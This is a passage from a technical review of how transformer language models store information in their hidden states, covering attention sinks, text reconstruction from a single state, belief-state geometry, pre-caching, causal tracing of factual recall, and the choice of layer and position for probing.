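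According to the bound, the last state can respond more strongly to a change in one token when the model has more layers and heads and when the text is longer. Too strong a response is also a problem, because if every position draws heavily on all the others in every layer, the states at different positions become increasingly alike. The 2025 paper calls this over-mixing and argues that attention sinks help prevent it. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so it cannot attend to nothing, but it can add almost nothing to the residual stream by giving most of its weight to a first token with a very small value vector.

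For example, one head in Gemma 7B's first layer attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe. Otherwise it attends to the BOS token before the text, which has the smallest value vector in the example. To test the effect on mixing, Barbero and colleagues changed a single word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best". The change spread much more strongly to other positions when they removed BOS.

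If sinks limit mixing, they should be more common in larger models and in models trained on longer sequences, and both predictions held. In Llama 3.1 405B, 78% of heads gave the first token at least 80% of their attention on average, compared with 73% in the 70B model and 46% in the 8B model. In small models trained on the same amount of text, sinks hardly appeared with 128-token training sequences and became common with longer ones.

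The Gemma experiment is harder to interpret because removing BOS may disrupt a model in other ways. In one small model trained with BOS always as the first token, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Still, the Llama results suggest that in a large model most heads add little to the last state at any given moment, and that a minority do most of the copying from earlier tokens.

### Different states and finite precision

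Injectivity and representational collapse are compatible. In the averaging example, the averages for $k$ and $k+1$ ones differ for every $k$, but the difference shrinks towards zero as $k$ grows. The experimental results are also compatible, since Nikolaou and colleagues searched ordinary text and code, while Barbero and colleagues chose long rows of digits. A real model keeps two texts apart only if their states differ by enough to survive rounding.

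With 16-bit numbers, some collisions are unavoidable if texts are long enough. A state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits. Each token from a vocabulary of about 128,000 can carry up to 17 bits. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, use this reasoning to calculate the largest number of tokens $N$ that a vector of $d$ numbers with $b$ bits each can hold, given a vocabulary of size $|\mathcal{V}|$:

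$$N \le \frac{d \times b}{\log_2 |\mathcal{V}|} = \frac{4096 \times 16}{16.97} \approx 3860$$

Beyond this length, there are more possible texts than possible states, so some texts must share a state. But nearly all of these texts are meaningless strings of tokens. Real text is much more predictable, so it needs fewer bits per token, and every text people write could still have its own state.

To test how coarse the rounding has to be before ordinary texts collide, Von Strauss computed the final-token states of film reviews and web pages in bfloat16, then rounded each number to a set of evenly spaced levels. No texts collided before rounding or with 8-bit rounding. With 4-bit rounding, 1,713 pairs collided in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers.

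If the rounding levels are $\delta$ apart, rounding moves each number by at most $\delta/2$, so it moves a vector of $d$ numbers by at most $\sqrt{d}\,\delta/2$. Two states more than $\sqrt{d}\,\delta$ apart therefore cannot round to the same vector. In this test, $\delta$ depended on the largest value in each layer, so a few extreme values could make the rounding coarser for all the others. A quantiser that handles extreme values separately might avoid some of the collisions.

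A difference between two states that remains after rounding may still be too small for a linear probe to detect, because the probe has to separate it from all the other ways texts change the state.

### Reconstructing text from a single vector

In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct texts from the final-token state alone. They trained a small network, called an adapter, on 640,000 Wikipedia passages to turn the state into input vectors for a second, frozen language model, which then wrote out the text. On new passages of 16 tokens, the reconstructions scored between 0.45 and 0.64 on ROUGE-1, a measure of how many words two texts share, so roughly half of the words were right. When they paired states with unrelated texts in training, performance collapsed, which shows that the system was not simply producing typical Wikipedia sentences.

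Longer texts were harder to reconstruct. For Llama-3.1-8B, ROUGE-1 fell from about 0.60 with 8 tokens to about 0.36 with 64. The reconstructions preserved the general topic better than the wording. One passage introduced a list of 18 films submitted to the 37th Academy Awards, and the system, using only a state from Mistral-7B, changed these to 14 films and the 80th Academy Awards. With 256 tokens and a smaller Llama model, ROUGE-1 was 0.30, and some of that overlap must come from common words like "the". These results are a lower limit on what the states contain, since a better decoder might recover more.

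Recovery remains limited even when a model is trained for reconstruction. Li (2026), in *ReconSpan*, trained Pythia-410M to encode a text in its final state of 1,024 numbers, together with a decoder that reconstructs the text from that state, working backwards from the last token. The system reconstructed 70% of 8-token texts exactly, 45% of 16-token texts, 2% of 32-token texts and no 64-token texts. At every length up to 256 tokens, it recovered an average unbroken run of about 6 to 11 tokens at the end of the text. It recovered recent tokens best partly because training often asked for only the end of the text. By Kuratov and colleagues' formula, 1,024 16-bit numbers could hold about 1,050 tokens from Pythia's vocabulary. When Li trained other models to use these encoded states directly, the other models identified topics reliably but had difficulty with exact details.

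Kuratov and colleagues got much closer to the theoretical limit by optimising a separate vector for each text. They put the vector before the text in a frozen model's input and adjusted it until the model correctly predicted more than 99% of the tokens, each from the vector and the true preceding tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, one vector was enough for 1,568 tokens from a book. The model can predict some of the tokens without the vector because it has learned English. The vector added about 1,094 correct tokens on average, or 28% of the theoretical limit. One vector was also enough for 792 tokens of random words, where knowledge of English helps very little.

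These vectors differ from natural hidden states in that a search optimised each one for a single text, and every later position can attend to it in every layer. But they show that a vector of 4,096 numbers can hold more than a thousand tokens in a form the model can use. Lack of space therefore does not explain why researchers have recovered so few exact tokens from the final-token states that models compute themselves.

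## Why next-token training makes the last state a summary

A language model is trained to predict the next token and gets no direct reward for storing earlier ones. This may be partly why exact wording is so hard to recover from the final token's state. But training does favour storing some information about the earlier text, because the model predicts the next token using only the last layer's state at the current position.

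Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024), in *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, work out what such a state should contain. Let $r_n$ be the final-token state after the prefix $x_{1:n}$. The output step is a fixed function $g$ of that state:

$$p(x_{n+1}\mid x_{1:n}) = g(r_n)$$

A summary $s(x_{1:n})$ is predictive sufficient if

$$p(x_{n+1}\mid x_{1:n}) = p(x_{n+1}\mid s(x_{1:n}))$$

The summary is then as useful as the whole prefix for predicting the next token. A model with perfect forecasts must have a predictive sufficient statistic in its final-token state, because otherwise $g$ could not produce the right probabilities.

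### Three cases with a known answer

Nobody can write down such a statistic for English, so Zhang and colleagues chose three kinds of artificial data for which they could derive one.

Data are exchangeable when the order of the tokens does not affect their probability, as with repeated tosses of a biased coin. Predicting the next toss requires only the number of tosses so far and the number of heads. For draws from a Gaussian distribution with unknown mean and variance, the number of draws so far and their sample mean and variance are enough.

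In a latent state model, a hidden variable $z$ changes from step to step and determines which tokens are likely. The forecast is

$$p(x_{n+1}\mid x_{1:n}) = \sum_{z} p(x_{n+1}\mid z)\; p(z_{n+1}=z\mid x_{1:n})$$

The prefix affects only the second factor, so the probability distribution over the hidden variable is a predictive sufficient statistic.

With discrete hypotheses, one source from a fixed set generates the whole sequence, and the distribution over possible sources plays the same role. In the experiment, each "token" was a point drawn at random from one of 784 rectangles.

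Zhang and colleagues trained three-layer transformers with 128-dimensional states on each kind of data, then trained linear probes on the last token's state. After 50 points, the probe identified the right rectangle 99.5% of the time on an evenly spaced grid and 88.5% of the time on an uneven one. In the latent state model, which had four hidden states, a probe recovered the distribution for the next step with 90.8% accuracy. One token later, probes recovered the updated distribution from the new state with 86.5% accuracy and the old one with only 66.6%, though the latter figure varied a lot between runs.

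In the Gaussian case, probes recovered the variance as well as the mean, even though the loss rewarded the model only for predicting the mean.

A state of 128 numbers could store ten earlier draws, and a linear probe could then compute their mean. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues probed the state at the tenth token. The probes recovered the mean and standard deviation of the first ten tokens, and they recovered the tenth token perfectly, but their estimates of the other nine were noisy. Some correlation between those estimates and the true values is unavoidable, since every draw gives some information about the distribution it comes from. The nine values may still be recoverable in principle, because different prefixes almost always have different states, but a linear probe can't recover them accurately.

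However, predictive sufficiency does not fully explain why the last state summarises the text, because the next-token probabilities alone satisfy it. A state containing only those probabilities (60% for "are", 25% for "were", and so on) would be sufficient but of little use for probing other properties. We still need to explain why states contain information about the text beyond these probabilities.

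### Belief states

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) look for that kind of information. They use hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states and emit a token at each move. These hidden states belong to the process that generates the text, not to the transformer. A belief state is a probability distribution over the process's hidden states, given the tokens so far.

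Their simplest example, the Zero-One-Random process, repeats a pattern of 0, then 1, then a random bit. It has three hidden states. $S_0$ always emits 0 and moves to $S_1$, $S_1$ always emits 1 and moves to $S_R$, and $S_R$ emits 0 or 1 with equal probability and moves back to $S_0$. An observer who knows these rules but not the current state updates a belief $\eta$ after each token $x$:

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

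The entry of $T^{(x)}$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that the process, when in state $i$, emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. Dividing by the denominator makes the probabilities sum to one; $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones.

Suppose the observer starts with a belief of 1/3 in each state and sees a 0. The process cannot have been in $S_1$. It may have been in $S_0$ and moved to $S_1$, which has probability 1/3, or it may have been in $S_R$, emitted a random 0 and moved to $S_0$, which has probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. After rescaling, the belief is 1/3 for $S_0$, 2/3 for $S_1$ and 0 for $S_R$. If the next token is 1, the process must have been in $S_1$, so the observer is certain that it is now in $S_R$.

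| Prefix | Belief in $S_0$, $S_1$, $S_R$ | Chance that the next token is 0 | Chance that the token after next is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 01 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

All three prefixes lead to the same next-token forecast, so they can't be distinguished by that forecast alone. However, they lead to different beliefs and different forecasts for the token after next.

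### Belief states in trained transformers

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer only on the tokens from a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three possible tokens. A belief over the three states can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and the beliefs that Mess3 produces form an intricate fractal. They then used linear regression to predict the correct belief from the last layer's 64-number state, and the predictions reproduced the fractal.

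A regression on 64 numbers might produce an impressive picture from almost anything, so the researchers ran several controls. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and the regression's error fell as the model's forecasts improved. A regression fitted on 20% of the data reproduced the fractal on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs, pairing each state with the belief for some other prefix, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle.

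In Mess3, different beliefs also lead to different next-token forecasts, so the result could reflect the forecasts alone. Shai and colleagues separated the two with a second process, Random-Random-XOR (RRXOR), which emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. An observer can hold 36 distinct beliefs about the state of this process, and many of them give the same next-token forecast. The distances between the transformer's representations of these beliefs closely matched those between the true beliefs ($R^2$ = 0.95) and matched those between next-token forecasts much less well ($R^2$ = 0.31).

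However, they found this structure only when they joined the states from all layers at a position into one vector. No single layer, including the last, represented it well. A researcher who probed one layer at a time could wrongly conclude that the model had not learned the structure of RRXOR.

### From toy processes to text

These processes have at most five hidden states. The process behind natural text would have so many that a full belief state could not fit into the residual stream, so a model would have to compress it. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) found that transformers can do this by keeping a separate belief about each of several combined processes. They combined five independent processes, so that each token encoded one output from every process. A joint belief over all five needs 242 dimensions, while five separate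 beliefs need only 10. The states of the trained transformers varied almost entirely within about 10 dimensions, even in models with room for the joint belief. When the processes were not fully independent, separate beliefs gave worse predictions, but the models still learned them first and added dimensions only later in training.

Jerpelea (2026) moves closer to real language in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*. Gemma-2-2B wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea added one of eight vectors to its residual stream, which subtly changed its choice of words. The vectors formed a ring, and at each token Jerpelea kept the current vector with 95% probability or switched to one of its two neighbours. A transformer with 110 million parameters then learned from these documents alone. An ideal observer who knew the ring and Gemma's exact probabilities picked the active vector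 76.2% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. A linear regression on the transformer's best layer picked it 57.7% of the time and predicted the ideal observer's beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.49.

Most of this score does not depend on the ring. A second transformer, trained on documents in which any vector could follow any other, still reached an $R^2$ of 0.41 on the original documents. Both models could identify the current vector from recent words. The first model's advantage disappeared in the part of each document before the first switch, where knowledge of the ring does not help. This supports Jerpelea's view that the remaining 0.08 comes from having learned how the hidden variable moves.

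Models trained on ordinary text provide less evidence. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of features that together might encode a belief. In five of the 13 candidate groups, the features together predicted upcoming tokens better than the group's best single feature did. Only one of those five, which seems to represent grammatical person, also scored high when Levinson altered the states to change the model's output. Its score of 0.419 was not far above the 0.358 of the best randomly assembled group, and Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

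### Why keep more than the next token needs?

The loss at a single position depends only on the model's prediction of the next token, so it gives the model no reason to distinguish "01" from an empty prefix. Shai and colleagues point out that the distinction matters one token later, when a model that has discarded it will make a worse prediction.

This argument is conclusive for an LSTM, but a transformer can attend to the earlier tokens again and compute the belief state when needed. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) stresses this point and cites a theorem by Hu and colleagues that next-token training alone does not guarantee a belief state in the last layer, even if the model's predictions are perfect.

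Ordinary next-token training doesn't guarantee that the last state summarises the text before it, but Teoh and colleagues add a second objective that does. During training, a small network must predict the last layer's next state, $r_{n+1}$, from the current state $r_n$ and the next token. If it predicts perfectly, $r_n$ is enough to forecast the rest of the text, because the output step gives the probabilities for the next token, the small network turns $r_n$ and that token into $r_{n+1}$, and the two steps can repeat until the text ends.

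Later positions cannot attend to the last layer's states, so extra information that matters only for later tokens has to be in an earlier layer. This fits the RRXOR result and is consistent with Shai and colleagues, who claim only that a belief state should exist across all the layers at a position.

### Reading later tokens from one state

Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, tested how much a single state reveals about later tokens in GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. For example, the model continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City", and they asked whether the state at "in" already contains information about "York".

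The researchers tried several methods. One used a linear model to predict the later token directly from the state. Another copied the state into a run on an unrelated prompt, such as "Tell me something about", and checked whether the model continued with "New York City". The most successful method replaced this prompt with ten artificial input vectors, optimised to bring out the later tokens. It predicted the token after next with more than 48% accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a baseline that used only the frequencies of token pairs. Accuracy was highest for states from the middle layers, whereas accuracy for the next token was highest in the last layer.

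The 48% reflects more than the content of the state. The method also supplied the correct next token, such as "New", and the copied state passed through the rest of GPT-J, which could complete common phrases on its own. The linear models, which had only the state, reached about 25% in a middle layer. Pal and colleagues also tested only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which are probably easier than average.

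Other work extends the idea to longer stretches of text. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes a study by Pochinkov and colleagues that found information about paragraph topics in the state at the line break between two paragraphs.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two reasons why a state might contain information about later tokens. In pre-caching, the model computes features because they will help at a later position, even though they don't help predict the next token. Breadcrumbs are features that help predict the next token and happen to be useful later as well. In "The keys to the cabinet are", for example, knowing that "keys" is plural hardly helps to predict the word after "to". If the model records this information at "to" for use at "cabinet", that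 is pre-caching. At "cabinet", the same information helps to predict "are", so it is a breadcrumb if a later position also uses it to predict "they".

Training can produce pre-caching because the error at a later position propagates back through attention and changes the weights that computed earlier states. Wu and colleagues block this path in "myopic training", which trains each position's state only for its own prediction. The resulting increase in loss, called the myopia gap, measures how much the model gains from pre-caching.

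They first built a task that requires it. At each position $n$ the model receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. The correct output is

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1-z_n)\,x_n$$

The value $\sin(10\,x_n)$ never helps at position $n$, but it may be needed at one of the next ten positions. Each needs it with probability $p = 0.01$, so there is only about a 10% chance that any of them will. The model computed it anyway, and linear probes found it after the first of two layers. The loss was 0.096 with normal training and 1.10 with myopic training, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero.

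On ordinary text, the gap between normal and myopic training was small. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters had a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a version that could not attend to earlier positions had a loss of 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of attention, which favours the breadcrumbs hypothesis. The gap grew with model size in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Today's largest models are much larger, so pre-caching may matter more in them.

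How much a model's states reveal about what comes later also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a small model's states over the prefix reveal about the last-layer states it produces later, as it writes. When the model wrote sentences from an artificial grammar, this shared information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. When it had to find a path through a network of nodes, the prefix states revealed more about the second intermediate node than about the first. They also contained information about a correct path that the model did not choose. These measurements combine the states at all positions in the prefix, so they do not show how much of this information the last position holds.

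*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) adds a third source of such features, circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every position. If it learns to compute whether a subject is singular or plural because this helps just before a verb, it may also compute this at positions where it has no immediate use.

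They separated the three sources in a model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Probes could recover the contents of squares that have no effect on which moves are legal next, though less accurately than the contents of squares that do. Circuit sharing contributed the most to the model's representation of these irrelevant squares, pre-caching contributed a little, and the next-move forecast contributed nothing measurable.

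On simple children's stories, Rofin and colleagues found a much larger myopia gap (losses of 2.53 and 3.29) than Wu and colleagues had. The two experiments used different texts and model sizes. Rofin and colleagues also blocked more of the training signal, including the part that teaches the model which keys and values to compute for earlier tokens, and this may explain some of the difference. Even so, probes recovered parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well from both versions of the model. Simple syntax evidently helps predict the next word enough that the model learns it without pre-caching.

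An experiment on Gemma 2 2B tested whether pre-caching explains results like those of Future Lens. The researchers removed one feature at a time from the state at a position and measured the ratio of its effect on later predictions to its effect on the next one. A high ratio suggests that the feature serves pre-caching. They also trained linear maps to predict tokens several positions ahead from a single state, and these maps relied less on high-ratio features than on features that mainly affect the next token. So pre-caching occurs, but the information about later tokens that a linear map can read seems to consist mostly of breadcrumbs. The ratio describes only the finished model, and a feature may have served a different purpose earlier in training.

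### Limits of the argument

The argument from predictive sufficiency applies to perfect forecasts, and real models are imperfect. A model may lack useful information because it never learned to compute it, or because the information would barely improve its accuracy. In Jerpelea's experiment, knowing the hidden variable would have improved the forecasts, but the regression recovered it much less accurately than the ideal observer could infer it.

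The argument also doesn't establish how the state encodes the information. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that solves RRXOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Experiments, not the argument, show that training tends to produce states from which a linear probe can read the beliefs.

Training also doesn't encourage a model to make a fact easy to read from its state if the fact has no bearing on what comes next. For instance, whether a prefix contains an even number of letters hardly ever affects its continuation. Injectivity implies that the final-token state almost always determines the answer, but a probe might need an enormous amount of data and computation to extract it. If a simple probe fails on such a property, the most likely explanation is that the property wasn't useful for predicting the next token.

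## Which positions and layers hold the information

A probe can also fail because the researcher trained it at the wrong position or layer. The last position has access to the whole prefix, but a property may be easier to read somewhere else. Researchers have studied this most closely for factual recall, where a model completes a prompt like "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". The word "Paris" does not occur in the prompt, so attention cannot copy it from an earlier token and the model has to supply it from its weights.

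### From "Tower" to "of"

Typically, the early and middle layers add facts about the Eiffel Tower to the state at "Tower", the last token of the subject and the first position that can attend to the whole name. Meanwhile, the state at "of" comes to encode that the answer should be a city, based on the words before it. In later layers, attention moves "Paris" from the state at "Tower" to the state at "of".

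The evidence for the first step comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, who introduced causal tracing. They run the model three times on each prompt:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, so the model usually gets the answer wrong.
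3. In the restoration run, they add the same noise but put back one clean state, at position $i$ and layer $\ell$, and let the model continue from there.

If $P$, $P_*$ and $P_*^{(i,\ell)}$ are the probabilities of the right answer in the three runs, the total effect of the noise and the indirect effect of the restored state are

$$\mathrm{TE} = P - P_*, \qquad \mathrm{IE}_i^{\ell} = P_*^{(i,\ell)} - P_*$$

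Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the state at the last subject token after layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points, almost half. Restoring states at the last position also had a strong effect, but only in the last layers. This is expected, because the model makes its prediction from the final state at that position.

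At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. When the researchers held the MLPs at their corrupted values, restoring a state from one of the lowest layers no longer helped, but restoring one from a higher layer did. The clean low-layer state evidently identifies the subject, and the MLPs above it add facts about that subject.

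Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, tested at which layers information reaches the last position. Their method, attention knockout, sets entries of the attention mask to $-\infty$ so that the last position cannot attend to chosen earlier positions. They blocked nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, on about 1,200 correctly completed prompts per model. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words cut it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. The last position therefore receives information about which kind of fact the prompt asks for before it retrieves the fact.

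Geva and colleagues examined the subject's state by applying the model's output step to it, as if it were a last-layer state, and taking the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Switching off the early MLPs at the subject's position reduced that share by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%.

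When tokens were ranked by the subject's hidden state, the right answer was usually far from the top. Its average rank was about 1,000 out of some 50,000 tokens in cases where attention later brought it to the last position. Attention therefore selects one fact from many. In 68.2% of prompts, attention's output at the last position ranked the eventual answer first in at least one layer, compared with 31.3% for the MLPs' output.

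A probe for the city could therefore succeed at "Tower" several layers before it succeeds at "of". It might succeed at "Tower" even when the prompt asks who designed the building, whereas the state at "of" is much less likely to contain facts that the prompt doesn't ask for.

### Several paths to one fact

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) used causal tracing to find the same two sites in four models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. The last subject token mattered in the early to middle layers, mainly through the MLPs, and the answer position mattered in the upper layers, mainly through attention. These models have no causal mask, so "Eiffel" can attend to "Tower" even though it comes later. The mask is therefore probably not the only reason why facts about a subject collect at the last token of its name.

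The roles of MLPs and attention vary more across models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) compared several families of GPT-type models and found that in Qwen and DeepSeek models, early attention layers contributed more to factual recall at the last subject token than the MLPs did. Directly blocking each module's output confirmed this.

Researchers have also questioned whether a model stores a fact in a single location. Meng and colleagues made GPT-2 XL place the Space Needle in Paris by changing the weights of one middle-layer MLP, and this kind of edit worked for 99.8% of the facts in one test. But Hase and colleagues, cited by Geva and colleagues, later changed facts by editing layers that causal tracing had not identified. A successful edit in one layer is therefore weak evidence that the model stores the fact there.

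In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap examined what individual MLP neurons add to the residual stream. They found that models recall facts through several paths. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but most of these neurons represent concepts related to the fact. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, promotes the token "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

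In a causal trace, restoring the state at "Tower" is enough to bring back much of the answer when the rest of the subject is corrupted. This does not show that the model depends on that state alone, and an average over 1,000 facts can hide differences between individual facts.

### Commas and full stops

In longer texts, information also collects at tokens before the last one. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) studied how models track whether a text is positive or negative. They gave Pythia-2.8B short stories in which one person loves parties, another hates them, and both are invited to a gala. The model had to predict whether one of them feels "excited" or "nervous". Several attention heads attended mainly to the comma after the phrase about that person ("John hates parties,"), although a comma has no sentiment of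 its own.

To measure how much the commas matter, the researchers took the attention values from a story with the opposite preferences and inserted them into the original run. They kept the attention weights fixed, so attention could not shift away from the altered positions. Replacing the values for the whole phrase, comma included, reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 75%. Replacing only those for the words before the comma reduced it by 38%, and replacing only those for the commas reduced it by 37%.

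In another version, a full stop followed each phrase, and the researchers varied how much irrelevant text came after it. With no extra text, changing the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of changing the phrases themselves. The ratio rose to 0.63 with 10 extra tokens and 1.15 with 22. The longest gap was only about a sentence, so the experiment doesn't show whether the trend continues over pages.

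The result also held for real film reviews. Tigges and colleagues first used short made-up reviews to find the direction in the hidden states along which swapping values between a positive and a negative review changed the model's answer most. They then removed this direction from the hidden states for real reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8B classified correctly. Removing it at every position lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%, while removing random directions had almost no effect. Removing it only at the commas lowered accuracy to 82%, so nearly half of the loss came from the commas. Replacing each comma's entire state with an average comma state lowered accuracy to 81%, which means that almost all the useful information at the commas for this task lay in that one direction.

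Such summaries form at nouns as well as at punctuation. In GPT-2-small, two attention heads gathered the sentiment of a review at the word "movie" near the end of the prompt, and in the party stories some of the information also went through the second mention of the person's name. A comma or a repeated noun comes after the words it summarises, and a later position can then attend to that one token instead of several.

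*LLM-Microscope* (2025) reports a cruder test of deleting punctuation and common function words from prompts. Models did consistently worse on tasks that required long contexts or specialist knowledge, even when GPT-4o chose the deletions to preserve the meaning. This fits the idea that these tokens store context, but deletion also makes the text less like the models' training data, which could lower their scores by itself. The experiments on sentiment avoid this problem because they leave the text intact.

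The hidden state at a full stop can hold information about which words appeared in the sentence and the role or position of each. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* tested sentences like "the actor will see the chef.", built from 77 occupations and five verbs. In Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B, linear probes on the last layer's state at the full stop recovered which occupations the sentence mentioned, and which was the subject and which the object. However, all the sentences followed the same pattern, so the subject was always the second word, and a probe that had learned word positions would do equally well.

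### Why middle layers often beat the last

The choice of layer also matters. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested text representations from every layer of several models on 32 tasks that involved classifying, clustering and ranking texts. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last layer. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

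The last layer's state is used only to predict the next token. At "of", it has to score "Paris" above every other token, so information about the text's topic or tone is no longer useful there unless it affects that choice. Middle layers still have to supply information to later layers and positions. This also fits the Future Lens experiments, in which middle layers revealed the most about the token after next.

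Skean and colleagues link the advantage to compression. Take the states of all tokens in a text at one layer as the rows of a matrix $Z$, and let $\lambda_i$ be the eigenvalues of $ZZ^\top$. The entropy of the layer is

$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

If five tokens have states of equal length at right angles to one another, all five eigenvalues are equal and $S = \log 5 \approx 1.61$. If all five states are identical, only one eigenvalue is above zero and $S = 0$. Low entropy therefore means the states at different positions are similar. In Pythia models, entropy drops sharply in the middle layers, more so in larger models, but this drop does not occur in BERT.

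Results from image models suggest that the training task matters more than the kind of data in determining which layer is most accurate. In four models that do not predict an image piece by piece, accuracy rose all the way to the last layer. In AIM, which predicts the next patch of an image much as GPT predicts the next token, accuracy peaked in the middle layers, where entropy also dipped. The dip indicates compression, but compression can't be the whole explanation for the peak, because BERT's middle layers also beat its last layer without a comparable dip.

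*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes a study of multilingual models in which the similarity between representations of different languages grew until about three quarters of the way through the model and then declined. The last layers have to produce words in one language, so a probe for meaning that should work across languages may do better on earlier layers.

The best layer depends on the property being probed, so the middle layer is not a safe default. *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026) points out that studies of layers also measure very different things, from probe accuracy to the geometry of the states. The best layer may also differ between a model and its fine-tuned version, because further training can change the hidden states. Qwen 2.5-Math, for example, which had extra training on mathematics and step-by-step reasoning, kept higher entropy than the ordinary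 Qwen 2.5.

### Combining several positions

If a researcher doesn't know which position to use, the probe can take a combination of all of them. For states $r_1, \dots, r_n$ at one layer, the common choices are:

| Method | Input to the probe |
|---|---|
| Last token | $r_n$ |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_j r_j$ |
| Maximum | for each coordinate, its largest value at any position |
| Learned attention | $\sum_j a_j r_j$, where $a_j = e^{u \cdot r_j} / \sum_i e^{u \cdot r_i}$ and $u$ is learned |

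For a linear probe with weights $w$ and threshold term $b$, taking the mean amounts to a vote, because

$$w \cdot \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_j r_j\Big) + b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \left(w \cdot r_j + b\right)$$

The probe's score for the text is the average of its scores at the individual positions. Whether averaging helps depends on how widely the information is spread. Suppose each position contributes independent noise of size $\sigma$ to the score. Averaging $n$ positions shrinks the noise to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. If every position carries a signal of size 1, the average keeps it, and the signal-to-noise ratio is $\sqrt{n}$ times better than at a single position. If only one position carries the signal, averaging shrinks it to $1/n$, and the ratio is $\sqrt{n}$ times worse than at that position. For a text of 100 tokens, $\sqrt{n}$ is 10. Topic and tone are likely to be closer to the first case, and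 a fact stated once is closer to the second.

The maximum preserves a strong signal from a single position, but only if the signal is a high value. The attention head from the earlier example marks plural nouns with +1, singular nouns with −1 and other words with 0, so the maximum is 0 both for a text whose only nouns are singular and for a text without nouns. The maximum also picks up the largest noise, which tends to grow with the length of the text.

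Learned attention can learn to weight the comma or the end of the name without the researcher specifying the position, because $u$ works like a trained query. But it adds one parameter for each dimension of the hidden state, so it needs more data and can overfit more easily.

Unlike a probe on the last token, a method that combines positions does not test whether information has reached that token. When a causal model reads "The keys to the cabinet", the state at "keys" already marks the word as plural before any attention takes place. A probe on the mean of the states can use this directly, so its success would not show that the information reached "cabinet".

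Developers of text embeddings, which are single vectors used to search and compare texts, go further and retrain the model. LLM2Vec, which Skean and colleagues examined, removes the causal mask from Llama 3 and then trains the model in two stages on unlabelled data. A second version adds a stage with labelled data. Small changes to a text, such as swapped letters, altered the representations less in both versions than in the original Llama 3. Entropy rose in the first version and fell in the second, so a good embedding model doesn't need one particular level of compression.

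The study of full stops indicates how much such training can matter. The researchers fitted a simple formula that treats each sentence vector as the sum of a subject part, a verb part and an object part. It explained more than 90% of the variation in the vectors of three embedding models. For the full-stop states of the three language models, they report only that it explained more than 60%. They suggest that the difference may be because the full-stop states were not trained to represent sentences. The language models also use those states to predict what comes after the full stop.

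### Choosing a position and a layer

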